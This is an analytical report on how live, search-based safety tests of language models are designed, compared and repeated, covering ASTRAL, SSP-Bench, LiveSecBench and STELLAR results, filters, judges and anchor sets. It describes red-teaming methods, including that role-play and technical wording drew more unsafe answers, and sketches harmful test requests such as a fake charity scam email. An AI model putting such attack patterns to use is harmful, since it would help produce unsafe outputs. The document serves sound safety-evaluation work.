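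prompts per version = 7.85 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 7.85 combines the 5% significance threshold with the 80% chance of detection. With rates of 0.71% and 1.19%, each version would need about 6,500 prompts, five times as many as it had. Each would need even more prompts if many of them concerned the same stories.

The January set was about that large, but there was no set made without search to compare it with. Arrieta and colleagues used only the version with search because it "showed best results" in the earlier study, where it led by 1,126 to 1,121. Dividing the 6,300 prompts equally between the versions with and without search would have tested search much better for the same money.

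Prompts based on more recent news did not produce more unsafe answers in this comparison. When the researchers sent the prompts to o3-mini, the November set was two months old and the January set was at most a few weeks old. The January set had a lower unsafe rate, 0.87% against 1.19% for the November set, although this difference could be due to chance.

### What the filter did to the comparison

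OpenAI's apparent input filter blocked different shares of the four sets, and the researchers counted blocked prompts as safe. Part of the difference between the sets may therefore come from the filter and not from the model:

| Version | Blocked | Reached the model | Unsafe rate among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored prompts only | 707 (56%) | 553 | 1.4% |
| Plus worked examples | 762 (60%) | 498 | 1.8% |
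| Plus search, November | 565 (45%) | 695 | 2.2% |
| Plus search, January | 2,457 (39%) | 3,843 | 1.4% |

Search produced two thirds more unsafe answers overall, but only about a fifth more per prompt that reached o3-mini. Of the six extra unsafe answers, between three and four would be expected because 197 more prompts got through. Only the remaining two or three could be due to the prompts being more effective.

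The recalculated rates are also imperfect, because the filter probably removed the most obviously harmful prompts and left a different mixture in each set. But they make the case for search look weaker. With rates of 1.8% and 2.2%, each version would need about 25,000 prompts that got past the filter to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which is unreasonably many for such a small effect.

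For a tester interested in the whole service, getting a prompt past the filter is a result in itself. The share of blocked prompts fell when search was added, by far too much to be chance. But the fall points to a weakness in the service only if the filter missed harmful requests, rather than search making the requests milder.

### The political prompts of January 2025

More than half of the confirmed unsafe answers in the January set were about politics, so Arrieta and colleagues suggest that recent controversial topics can provoke unsafe answers.

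The lack of a search-free set from January makes this hard to test, but the two search-free sets from November can serve as a rough control. Their prompts didn't depend on current news, and the researchers ran them on the same model within about a week of the others. Dividing the results by subject gives:

| Subject | Without search, November sets | With search, January set |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 2 of 180 (1.1%) | 29 of 450 (6.4%) |
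| The other 13 categories | 15 of 2,340 (0.64%) | 26 of 5,850 (0.44%) |

The gap for politics is the best evidence in either study that fresh content can matter. If the prompts were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. In the other 13 categories, the search-based prompts found no more unsafe answers than the older ones, and possibly slightly fewer.

Even the result for politics calls for caution, because of the repeated stories and disputed labels discussed earlier and because it is easy to find one striking category among 14 after seeing the results. The November search set also had many prompts about a recent election, but only 2 of its 90 political prompts drew confirmed unsafe answers.

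Even if the increase is real, it may have little to do with recency. Many of the January prompts were about Trump's pardons for the Capitol rioters, which were divisive. Prompts about an equally divisive event from 2015 might have drawn just as many answers that the checkers flagged. In that case, testers could write good political prompts about older events without searching for recent news.

### DeepSeek-R1 on the same prompts

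The 151 confirmed unsafe answers from DeepSeek-R1 and the 15 from o3-mini, compared earlier, were all responses to the November search set. The comparison included no prompts generated without live search, so it can't show whether search finds more unsafe answers.

The filter protected only o3-mini, but Arrieta and colleagues could partly correct for this with data they already have, by counting DeepSeek-R1's unsafe answers to only the 695 prompts that reached o3-mini. If DeepSeek-R1 also failed on about 12% of those, against 2.2% for o3-mini, the comparison would favour o3-mini itself, at least on prompts that a filter lets through. If DeepSeek-R1 failed on 3%, most of o3-mini's advantage would have come from the filter.

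The DeepSeek-R1 results suggest that a prompt's wording strongly affects whether the answer is unsafe. Prompts in slang or an uncommon dialect drew unsafe answers in 12 of 420 cases (2.9%), compared with 139 of 840 (16.5%) for the other four styles. Prompts that used technical terms or role-play were especially likely to draw unsafe answers. Arrieta and colleagues had search switched on for every style, so wording changed the unsafe rate nearly sixfold while the use of search stayed the same. The subjects may have varied somewhat between styles, and the model may have misunderstood some of the slang, but neither seems likely to explain such a large gap.

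The subjects on which DeepSeek-R1 did worst also don't suggest that the news caused its unsafe answers. Financial crime was the worst, followed by violence, terrorism and hate speech. Politics, where current events are most prominent, was not among the seven categories the researchers singled out.

They found DeepSeek-R1's unsafe answers more detailed and easier to classify than o3-mini's, many of which were borderline. The unsafe rate doesn't reflect this difference because it counts a borderline remark about politics the same as detailed help with a crime. Scoring the severity of each confirmed unsafe answer would help future tests measure the difference, and could also show whether search finds worse answers even when it doesn't find more of them.

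Another limitation is that Ugarte and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model *distilled* from DeepSeek-R1, which means its developers trained it to imitate the larger model's output. The full DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and could behave quite differently.

### Tests on newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the search ablation on models from 2025 or 2026. Ugarte and colleagues said in June 2025 that they were testing the full DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemma 3, but they do not seem to have published results. Running only the version with search on these models would not show whether search finds more unsafe answers.

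The closest thing to an independent replication is the STELLAR study of January 2026. Sorokin and colleagues ran ASTRAL against six models, including GPT-5-chat and DeepSeek-V3, and averaged the results over six runs. However, they used stored examples and no web search to make the test repeatable, and they acknowledge that this setup may not reflect how ASTRAL performs online.

ASTRAL found more unsafe answers than both random and combinatorial selection of prompt features on only two of the six models, and did about as well on the other four. Covering the whole grid evenly therefore seems to reveal few additional unsafe answers. This makes it more likely that ASTRAL's lead over BeaverTails came from the style of the prompts and the selected examples, although the comparison methods also used some features that ASTRAL lacks.

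The unsafe answers ASTRAL found were also less varied. Sorokin and colleagues grouped all the prompts that had drawn unsafe answers by similarity, then measured what share of the groups each method had reached. On DeepSeek-V3, ASTRAL reached 65% and random selection 89%. On GPT-5-chat, the figures were 93% and 96%. Live search might well improve variety because it supplies new subjects, though nobody seems to have measured this. Greater variety could be a better argument for search than the number of unsafe answers it finds.

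Other teams' tests, including AgenticEval, *AIR-BENCH Live* and SafetyQuizzer, used newer material. But each also changed something else, so they don't show whether live search itself finds more unsafe answers.

### Matched prompts with old and new events

The matched design described earlier for old and new drugs could also isolate the effect of current events. Events need more care, because they differ in prominence and in how controversial they are. A test might work like this:

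1. Choose pairs of events of the same kind and of similar prominence, such as two floods or two data leaks. One should be well within the model's training data and the other should have happened after the data ends.
2. Write one harmful request that fits both events, for example a request for an email that collects money for a fake flood charity. Change only the name, place and date.
3. Add two control versions of each request, one with no event and one with an invented event.
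4. Send all the versions to the same release of the model in random order, and record any that a filter blocks.
5. Give the judge a short description of each event. Then have people check the "unsafe" verdicts and a sample of the "safe" ones without knowing which version drew the answer.

The control versions would help to explain the results:

| Unsafe rates | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| New event higher than all the others | Something about real recent events |
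| New and invented events both higher than the old event | Unfamiliar names |
| All three events higher than no event | Concrete detail of any age |
| All about equal | The event makes no difference |

This test could be fairly small if the effect were as large as the one reported for Llama 2. If the unsafe rate were 1.7% for old events and 4.3% for new ones, and 4% of pairs had one safe and one unsafe answer, about 460 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With five requests for each pair of events, and a correlation of 0.05 between results on the same events, the test would need about 555 requests on 111 pairs of events. The main difficulty would be finding that many well-matched pairs.

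The same design could test the claim that older models gain more. A tester would choose events that happened after one model's training data ends but before another's does. If unfamiliarity is the cause, the older model should do worse on those events than on matched earlier events, and the newer model should do about equally well on both. A gap of the same size in both models would suggest that the events themselves are the cause.

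The prompts from these studies are public, so some of the work is already done. Arrieta and colleagues print one about how to spread disease deliberately in conflict zones "like Gaza". An editor could replace Gaza with the site of a much older war and leave the rest unchanged. The editor would have to leave out prompts that depend on details with no older equivalent, such as the one about making Canada the 51st state. Using a few hundred existing prompts would also avoid the suspicion that someone had written the pairs to favour one result.

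Matched prompts would miss one possible benefit of search, which is that an article might lead the generator to produce a kind of request that nobody would otherwise have included, such as one about a new method of fraud. To measure this, a tester could run the whole generator twice with identical settings, once with articles from the past month and once with archived articles from, for example, 2019. Both sets of prompts would then have the detail and tone of news reports and differ only in the age of the news. The tester would need to repeat each run several times with different articles, so that one unusual month of news doesn't determine the result.

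## Repeating a live test and comparing its results

When another team repeats a live test and gets a different unsafe rate, the cause may be a change in the model, the news, the generator, the judge or the services that connect them. The team has to be clear about what it repeated to know which of these explanations are possible.

### Rerunning, regenerating and comparing across dates

In a *rerun*, testers send the same saved prompts to the same model again. In a *regeneration*, they use the same method to write new prompts and send those to the model. In a *comparison across dates*, they compare results from different times, often for different models.

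| Type of repeat | What stays the same | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Prompts, model and judge | How much the answers and verdicts vary by chance |
| Regeneration | Method, sources, model and judge | How much the result depends on the particular prompts |
| Comparison across dates | Sometimes only the method | Whether safety has changed, if the tester can rule out other causes |

A rerun gives the narrowest range of results, which can make a test look more precise than it is. Suppose a model always answers 1,200 of 1,260 prompts safely and answers each of the other 60 unsafely half the time. It gives about 30 unsafe answers per run, a rate of 2.4%. If new prompts are equally difficult on average, 95% of runs would fall within these ranges:

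| Type of repeat | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Rerun of the same prompts | 22 to 38 |
| Regeneration with independent prompts | 19 to 41 |
| Regeneration with 45 prompts about each of 28 events | 11 to 49 |

The last row assumes a correlation of 0.05 between results on the same event, as in the earlier example of political prompts. A tester who reruns one saved set many times will never see this wider variation, because every run covers the same events.

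In their survey, Ulurmak and Kurban also distinguish running the same prompt template again, which tests whether the computation is repeatable, from changing the prompt's wording, its worked examples or the model's settings, which tests whether the measurement is robust. They cite experiments by Sclar and colleagues in which small formatting changes moved Llama 2 13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Those experiments tested ability, and Ulurmak and Kurban treat the same effect on safety scores as something researchers still need to test.

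### SSP-Bench's stability score

Deniz and colleagues measured the effect of regeneration directly. They ran the whole SSP-Bench process three times, ranked the models on each set of prompts and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ. Their *stability score* is:

stability = (1 + mean τ) ÷ 2

For safety, the agreement score was 0.966, which corresponds to a mean τ of 0.932. Without ties, the score is the share of model pairs that are in the same order in both runs, so about nine of the 276 pairs among 24 models would switch order. Unrelated rankings would score about 0.5, not 0 as they would on τ.

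This is good evidence that the choice of prompts did not determine the overall ranking. Deniz and colleagues also replaced the three small steering models with stronger ones, and τ between the old and new rankings was 0.928. That is almost the same as the agreement between ordinary runs, so the replacement changed the rankings no more than regeneration alone would.

Part of the stability comes from the large differences between the models, whose safety rates ranged from 51.7% to 99.4%. Even random selections from the pool of candidate prompts had an average stability of 0.945. A test of five models with nearly equal safety rates would probably be much less stable, even with equally good prompts.

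The score also doesn't measure whether the rates stay the same. If three models gave unsafe answers to 5%, 10% and 20% of the prompts in one run and to 10%, 20% and 40% in the next, the stability score would be a perfect 1. But a developer with a target of 5% would find that the first model met it in the first run and missed it in the second.

The runs were not fully independent either. Deniz and colleagues call them independent in the main text, but explain in the appendix that each new run takes account of earlier ones and favours prompts unlike theirs. The rankings could therefore agree less than those from independent runs, because the prompts differ more. They could also agree more, because each run uses the previous one to identify which prompts separate the models.

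More importantly for live testing, the score doesn't measure the effect of months of changing news, because all three runs used the same collection of AI incidents. The program searched the collection again each time, but the wording of the prompts probably changed much more than their subjects. In one example, three runs targeted satire about culture and religion, and produced a comedy routine about weddings, a meme about dress codes and a headline about an invented festival.

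To measure stability over time, a tester could generate two sets of prompts each month for six months and send them all to the same fixed models, with the same judge. Suppose τ averaged 0.93 between sets from the same month and 0.80 between sets from different months. The extra disagreement would then come from the changing material. The tester should also report how far each model's unsafe rate moved, which τ does not measure.

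### What changes between two runs

Search results are the most obvious source of change between runs. A query about fraud will return different articles in November and January. If the generator writes its own queries, as ASTRAL's probably does, those can differ too. Two runs on the same afternoon may therefore use different news.

The generator also chooses its words partly at random. Deniz and colleagues use *random seeds*, numbers that determine a program's random choices, for category selection, search queries and text generation. Reusing a seed can reproduce the program's own choices, but it cannot restore the original version of an article that a newspaper has since edited, and a commercial language model may return different text even with the same settings.

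A change of judge can move the unsafe rate while every answer stays the same. In the earlier example with 13% of answers unsafe, GPT-3.5 would report a rate of 13.8%. With GPT-4o's error rates, the reported rate would be:

0.76 × 13% + 0.014 × 87% = 11.1%

A tester who switched judges from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o could therefore report a fall of almost 3 points even if the tested model had not improved. Deniz and colleagues chose their main safety judge partly because its weights are public, so anyone can run the same version. Rerunning that judge should also make it possible to resolve the conflict between the two sets of rates in their paper, if they saved the models' answers.

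Finally, a company can change the model under test or the software around it. Deniz and colleagues warn that providers may update a model's weights without notice, so they recorded the identifiers of the commercial models they used in March and April 2026. An identifier helps most when it includes a version date. Their identifier for GPT-4o has no date, unlike the one for DeepSeek-R1, and OpenAI has released several versions of GPT-4o.

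### The services that ASTRAL depends on

ASTRAL's developers had to change their code between generating their first prompts in November 2024 and testing o3-mini in January 2025. Arrieta and colleagues report that OpenAI had deprecated the version of the interface that ASTRAL used. They do not name the version, but OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of products the company is retiring, lists December 18, 2024 as the closing date for the first test version of its Assistants interface. OpenAI had announced in April that this version would close by the end of the year.

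The migration did not solve the problem for long:

| Component | Role in ASTRAL | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants interface | Connects the generator to old prompts and search | OpenAI set its shutdown for August 26, 2026 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Generator and judge | OpenAI set the shutdown of the main version for October 23, 2026 |
| Tavily | Web search | Still in operation, under a new owner |

By November 2026, OpenAI no longer listed the Assistants interface or GPT-3.5 Turbo among its upcoming shutdowns, so both presumably closed on schedule.

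Tavily's position looks more secure. Nebius, a cloud computing company, announced on February 10, 2026 that it was buying the search service, according to Hogan Lovells (2026), the law firm that represented Tavily. Tavily told its customers that the interface would remain the same, and Nebius says that developers can keep using the service as they do today. ASTRAL's search code should therefore still work, but an old query may not return the same articles.

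Ugarte and colleagues published ASTRAL's code and a replication package, but these are not enough to repeat their experiment because the code depends on closed services. Another team would have to adapt the tool to OpenAI's newer interface and choose a new generator and judge. OpenAI recommends GPT-5.6 Terra as a substitute for GPT-3.5. A newer model might write more convincing prompts or refuse more often to write them, and either would change the unsafe rate.

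The best time to replace a component is while the old one still works. A tester can then run the old and new judges on the same answers, or have the old and new generators write prompts from the same articles, and measure the difference. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, which is enough time for this comparison. The notice for preview models can be as short as two weeks, so they are a poor choice for a test meant to be repeated.

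OpenAI is also retiring some of the models that ASTRAL tested. It scheduled GPT-4 and o3-mini to shut down on the same day as GPT-3.5, and the last 2024 versions of GPT-4o to shut down on January 14, 2027. Once o3-mini shuts down, people outside OpenAI normally cannot send it the prompts that the filter blocked. Anyone who has kept a copy of the weights can still run the open models, such as Llama 2 and Mistral.

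OpenAI is shutting down Evals, its product for testing models, on November 30, 2026. Testers who keep their prompts and results only on such a platform could lose them when it closes.

### A saved live test is a static dataset

Arrieta and colleagues reused all 3,780 of the November 2024 prompts to test o3-mini. The prompts were only two months old, but they were already a static dataset, because any live test becomes static once someone saves and reuses its prompts.

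Reusing the prompts let Arrieta and colleagues compare o3-mini with models they had tested earlier. On the same prompts, GPT-3.5 as judge had flagged 752 answers from GPT-3.5, 215 from GPT-4o, 166 from GPT-4 and 95 from Llama 2. It flagged only 49 from o3-mini. If they had used new prompts, they couldn't have told how much of the difference came from the news rather than from the models.

Sending two models the same prompts does not guarantee an equal comparison, because a filter may block some prompts before they reach a model. OpenAI's apparent filter blocked 2,034 of the 3,780 prompts, so o3-mini received only 1,746 and gave flagged answers to 49 of them (2.8%). Llama 2 received all 3,780 and gave flagged answers to 95 (2.5%). As with DeepSeek-R1, a fairer comparison would count only Llama 2's flagged answers to the prompts that reached o3-mini.

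### When the month decides the ranking

Comparing models on different sets of prompts can put the wrong one first. In this invented example, a tester generates 1,000 prompts in March and tests model A, then generates another 1,000 in June and tests model B. A gives 60 unsafe answers and B gives 90, so A appears safer. The tester later sends both sets to both models:

| | March prompts | June prompts |
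|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6% unsafe | 12% unsafe |
| Model B | 4% unsafe | 9% unsafe |

B is safer on both sets. It looked worse in the original comparison, at 9% against A's 6%, only because the June prompts were harder, perhaps because they covered a bitter election campaign. The gaps of 2 and 3 points between the models are each just larger than the 95% margin of error if the prompts are independent.

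If A had instead been safer in March and B in June, no single ranking would be right for both months. The tester would need to find out which subjects caused the reversal and choose the model that handles the more important ones better.

Live leaderboards can easily end up comparing scores from different versions of a test. QCRI periodically regenerates the public SSP-Bench safety test and runs each evaluation on the latest version, so a model tested in spring and another tested in autumn may have received different prompts. Readers need the version number next to each score, and preferably a new result for every model whenever the prompts change. Retesting 20 models on a test the size of ASTRAL's would mean collecting and judging 25,200 new answers for each update.

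### Saving the articles and answers

The easiest remedy is to save everything at the time of the test, including prompts, search queries, articles, answers, verdicts, software versions and dates. If each of 1,260 prompts used five articles of 10 kilobytes, the articles would take up only 63 megabytes. Publishing the articles is harder because news organisations own the copyright, but a tester can keep the full text in a private archive and publish each article's web address and retrieval date.

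A tester can run the saved prompts on a new model. Another team can generate new prompts from the saved articles to see how much the result depends on the prompt generator. Saved answers are especially valuable for commercial models, because a new judge can assess them even after the company has shut the model down.

An archive of search results covers only the queries the generator made. A *frozen web collection* is a fixed copy of many web pages with its own fixed search program, so a new generator can run new queries and still draw on the same material. Sorokin and colleagues ran ASTRAL without web search to make their comparison repeatable, but with a frozen collection they could have kept the search step.

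However, such a collection starts to age the day it is made. Collecting new copies every month would solve this but require much more storage, legal work and maintenance. A few copies from well-chosen months would be enough for the comparison of recent and archived news described in the previous section.

SSP-Bench's privacy test inserts invented personal details into a fixed set of documents. This shows on a small scale how a fixed collection can produce new prompts. Deniz and colleagues can recreate the test exactly with the same random seed or generate new details with a different seed. The stability score for privacy was 0.978, slightly higher than the score for safety. But the documents and the types of request stay the same, so a new seed adds nothing about current events.

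### Dated releases

A dated release gives each set of prompts a version name and keeps it unchanged until the next. LiveSecBench works like this, and its first two releases show what a date can and cannot do. These are the overall scores of three models that appeared in both:

| Model | October 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 77.3 | 73.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 76.9 | 62.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.5 | 82.1 |

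DeepSeek-R1's score fell by 14.5 points in six weeks. The model is unlikely to have become less safe, because the number in its name identifies a fixed version. The drop more likely came from changes Li and colleagues had made to the questions, the dimensions and the list of competing models.

Readers can at least tell from the version names that the two scores come from different tests. To make the scores easier to compare, Li and colleagues could run a few of the December models on the October questions, or keep some questions in every release. Their policy of removing questions that most models can handle would make the second option less useful, because those questions would show whether a newer model had got worse at something older models did well.

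### Anchor sets and reference models

An *anchor set* is a group of test inputs that a tester keeps unchanged across versions. If a model's unsafe rate on the anchors changes, the cause must be the model, the service around it, the judge or chance, because the prompts are the same. The tester can rule out the judge by using the same one to evaluate both the old and new answers again.

A useful anchor set has to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between unsafe rates of 5% and 3%, a tester would need about 1,500 anchors per model, which is more prompts than a full ASTRAL run contains. About 780 would be enough if the tester compared the results prompt by prompt and only 4% of the anchors drew an unsafe answer from one model but not the other. With 300 anchors, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 3 percentage points, so the two models could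 easily appear equal.

Testers can also keep some models unchanged. Suppose that in the example of A and B, an open reference model answered 10% of the March prompts unsafely and 19.5% of the June prompts. The model's weights had not changed, so the June set was harder for it. To estimate how B would have done in March, the tester can use *odds*, the number of unsafe answers divided by the number of safe ones:

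- Reference model's odds: 100 ÷ 900 = 0.111 in March and 195 ÷ 805 = 0.242 in June, a ratio of 2.18
- B's odds in June: 90 ÷ 910 = 0.099
- B's estimated odds in March: 0.099 ÷ 2.18 = 0.045, or an unsafe rate of 4.3%

This is close to B's actual March rate of 4% and correctly puts B ahead of A. The tester would not need access to A or to the March prompts, which matters if a company has retired the older model.

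The estimate depends on the strong assumption that the June news is about equally difficult for both models. On SSP-Bench, GPT-4o did far worse on the new prompts than on static tests, while GPT-5 mini did slightly better. Testing several reference models from different developers would show how much the effect varies. If their odds ratios ranged from 1.2 to 4, the tester should not adjust B's score.

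Anchors also lose value over time because their subjects age and developers who obtain them may train on them. A very low unsafe rate on the anchors with an ordinary rate on new prompts would be a warning sign of such training. For example, if earlier models averaged 5% on the anchors and 8% on new prompts, a later model with 1% and 8% may have been trained narrowly on the anchors. It may also be better on older subjects in general, so the tester should write new prompts about those subjects before concluding that the developer trained on the anchors.

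### Publishing prompts or keeping them secret

Outsiders can check a test properly only if they can read its prompts. Because Ugarte and colleagues published examples of ASTRAL's prompts, for instance, readers can see that many of the examples ask for nothing harmful. But publication also lets developers train on the prompts. Ulurmak and Kurban write that keeping prompts private reduces leaks but limits outside checks, and that publishing them after a release improves scrutiny but can shorten the time they stay useful.

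Li and colleagues have published LiveSecBench's evaluation code but withheld its questions, citing their sensitive content. Other researchers can therefore inspect how the program matches models and calculates scores, but they cannot repeat the published result or judge whether a question deserved a refusal.

Test prompts also don't stay fully secret when the model runs on its developer's servers, because the tester has to send them there. A contract can forbid the developer to keep the prompts or train on them, but the tester usually can't confirm that the developer complies. Running an open model on the tester's own computer avoids this problem.

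Delayed publication is a reasonable compromise for the refreshed prompts in a live test. Once the June set is in use, the tester can publish the March set for others to examine. Developers may then train on the March set, but the tester no longer uses it. To prove that nobody has altered the prompts since March, the tester can publish a *cryptographic hash* of the file that month. The hash is a short code calculated from the file's contents, and it would no longer match if anyone changed a word.

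Delaying publication does not work for anchors, which have to remain useful for years. An independent reviewer could read all of them under a confidentiality agreement, but readers would have to trust the reviewer. The tester could also publish a random sample and replace it with new prompts, though every replacement makes new results harder to compare with older ones. Some prompts, such as detailed requests about weapons, may be too dangerous ever to publish.

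### The mix proposed in EvalSafetyGap

In EvalSafetyGap, Ulurmak and Kurban suggest combining several of these remedies: stable anchors, refreshed items that developers have not seen, dated releases, and periodic checks by people or against task-based evidence. They also say that testers who want to compare results over the long term must preserve the rules for generating prompts and the method for setting their difficulty. Otherwise, a later release could contain much harder prompts and still appear to be the same test.

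The combination makes sense because each part can fail in a way that another may reveal. Contamination can lower the unsafe rate on the anchors but should affect the refreshed prompts less. A difficult month of news can raise the rate on the refreshed prompts without affecting the anchors. A faulty judge can distort both rates, but people reading a sample of the answers can catch its errors.

Ulurmak and Kurban recommend the mix in a survey but do not test it. They also do not say how many anchors to use or how often to refresh the rest. These choices depend on the test's purpose. Someone tracking one model's progress needs many anchors, while someone looking for new kinds of failure should put more effort into refreshed prompts. A small team without the resources for either can still save its prompts, articles and answers, which takes little work during the test and may be impossible a year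 later.
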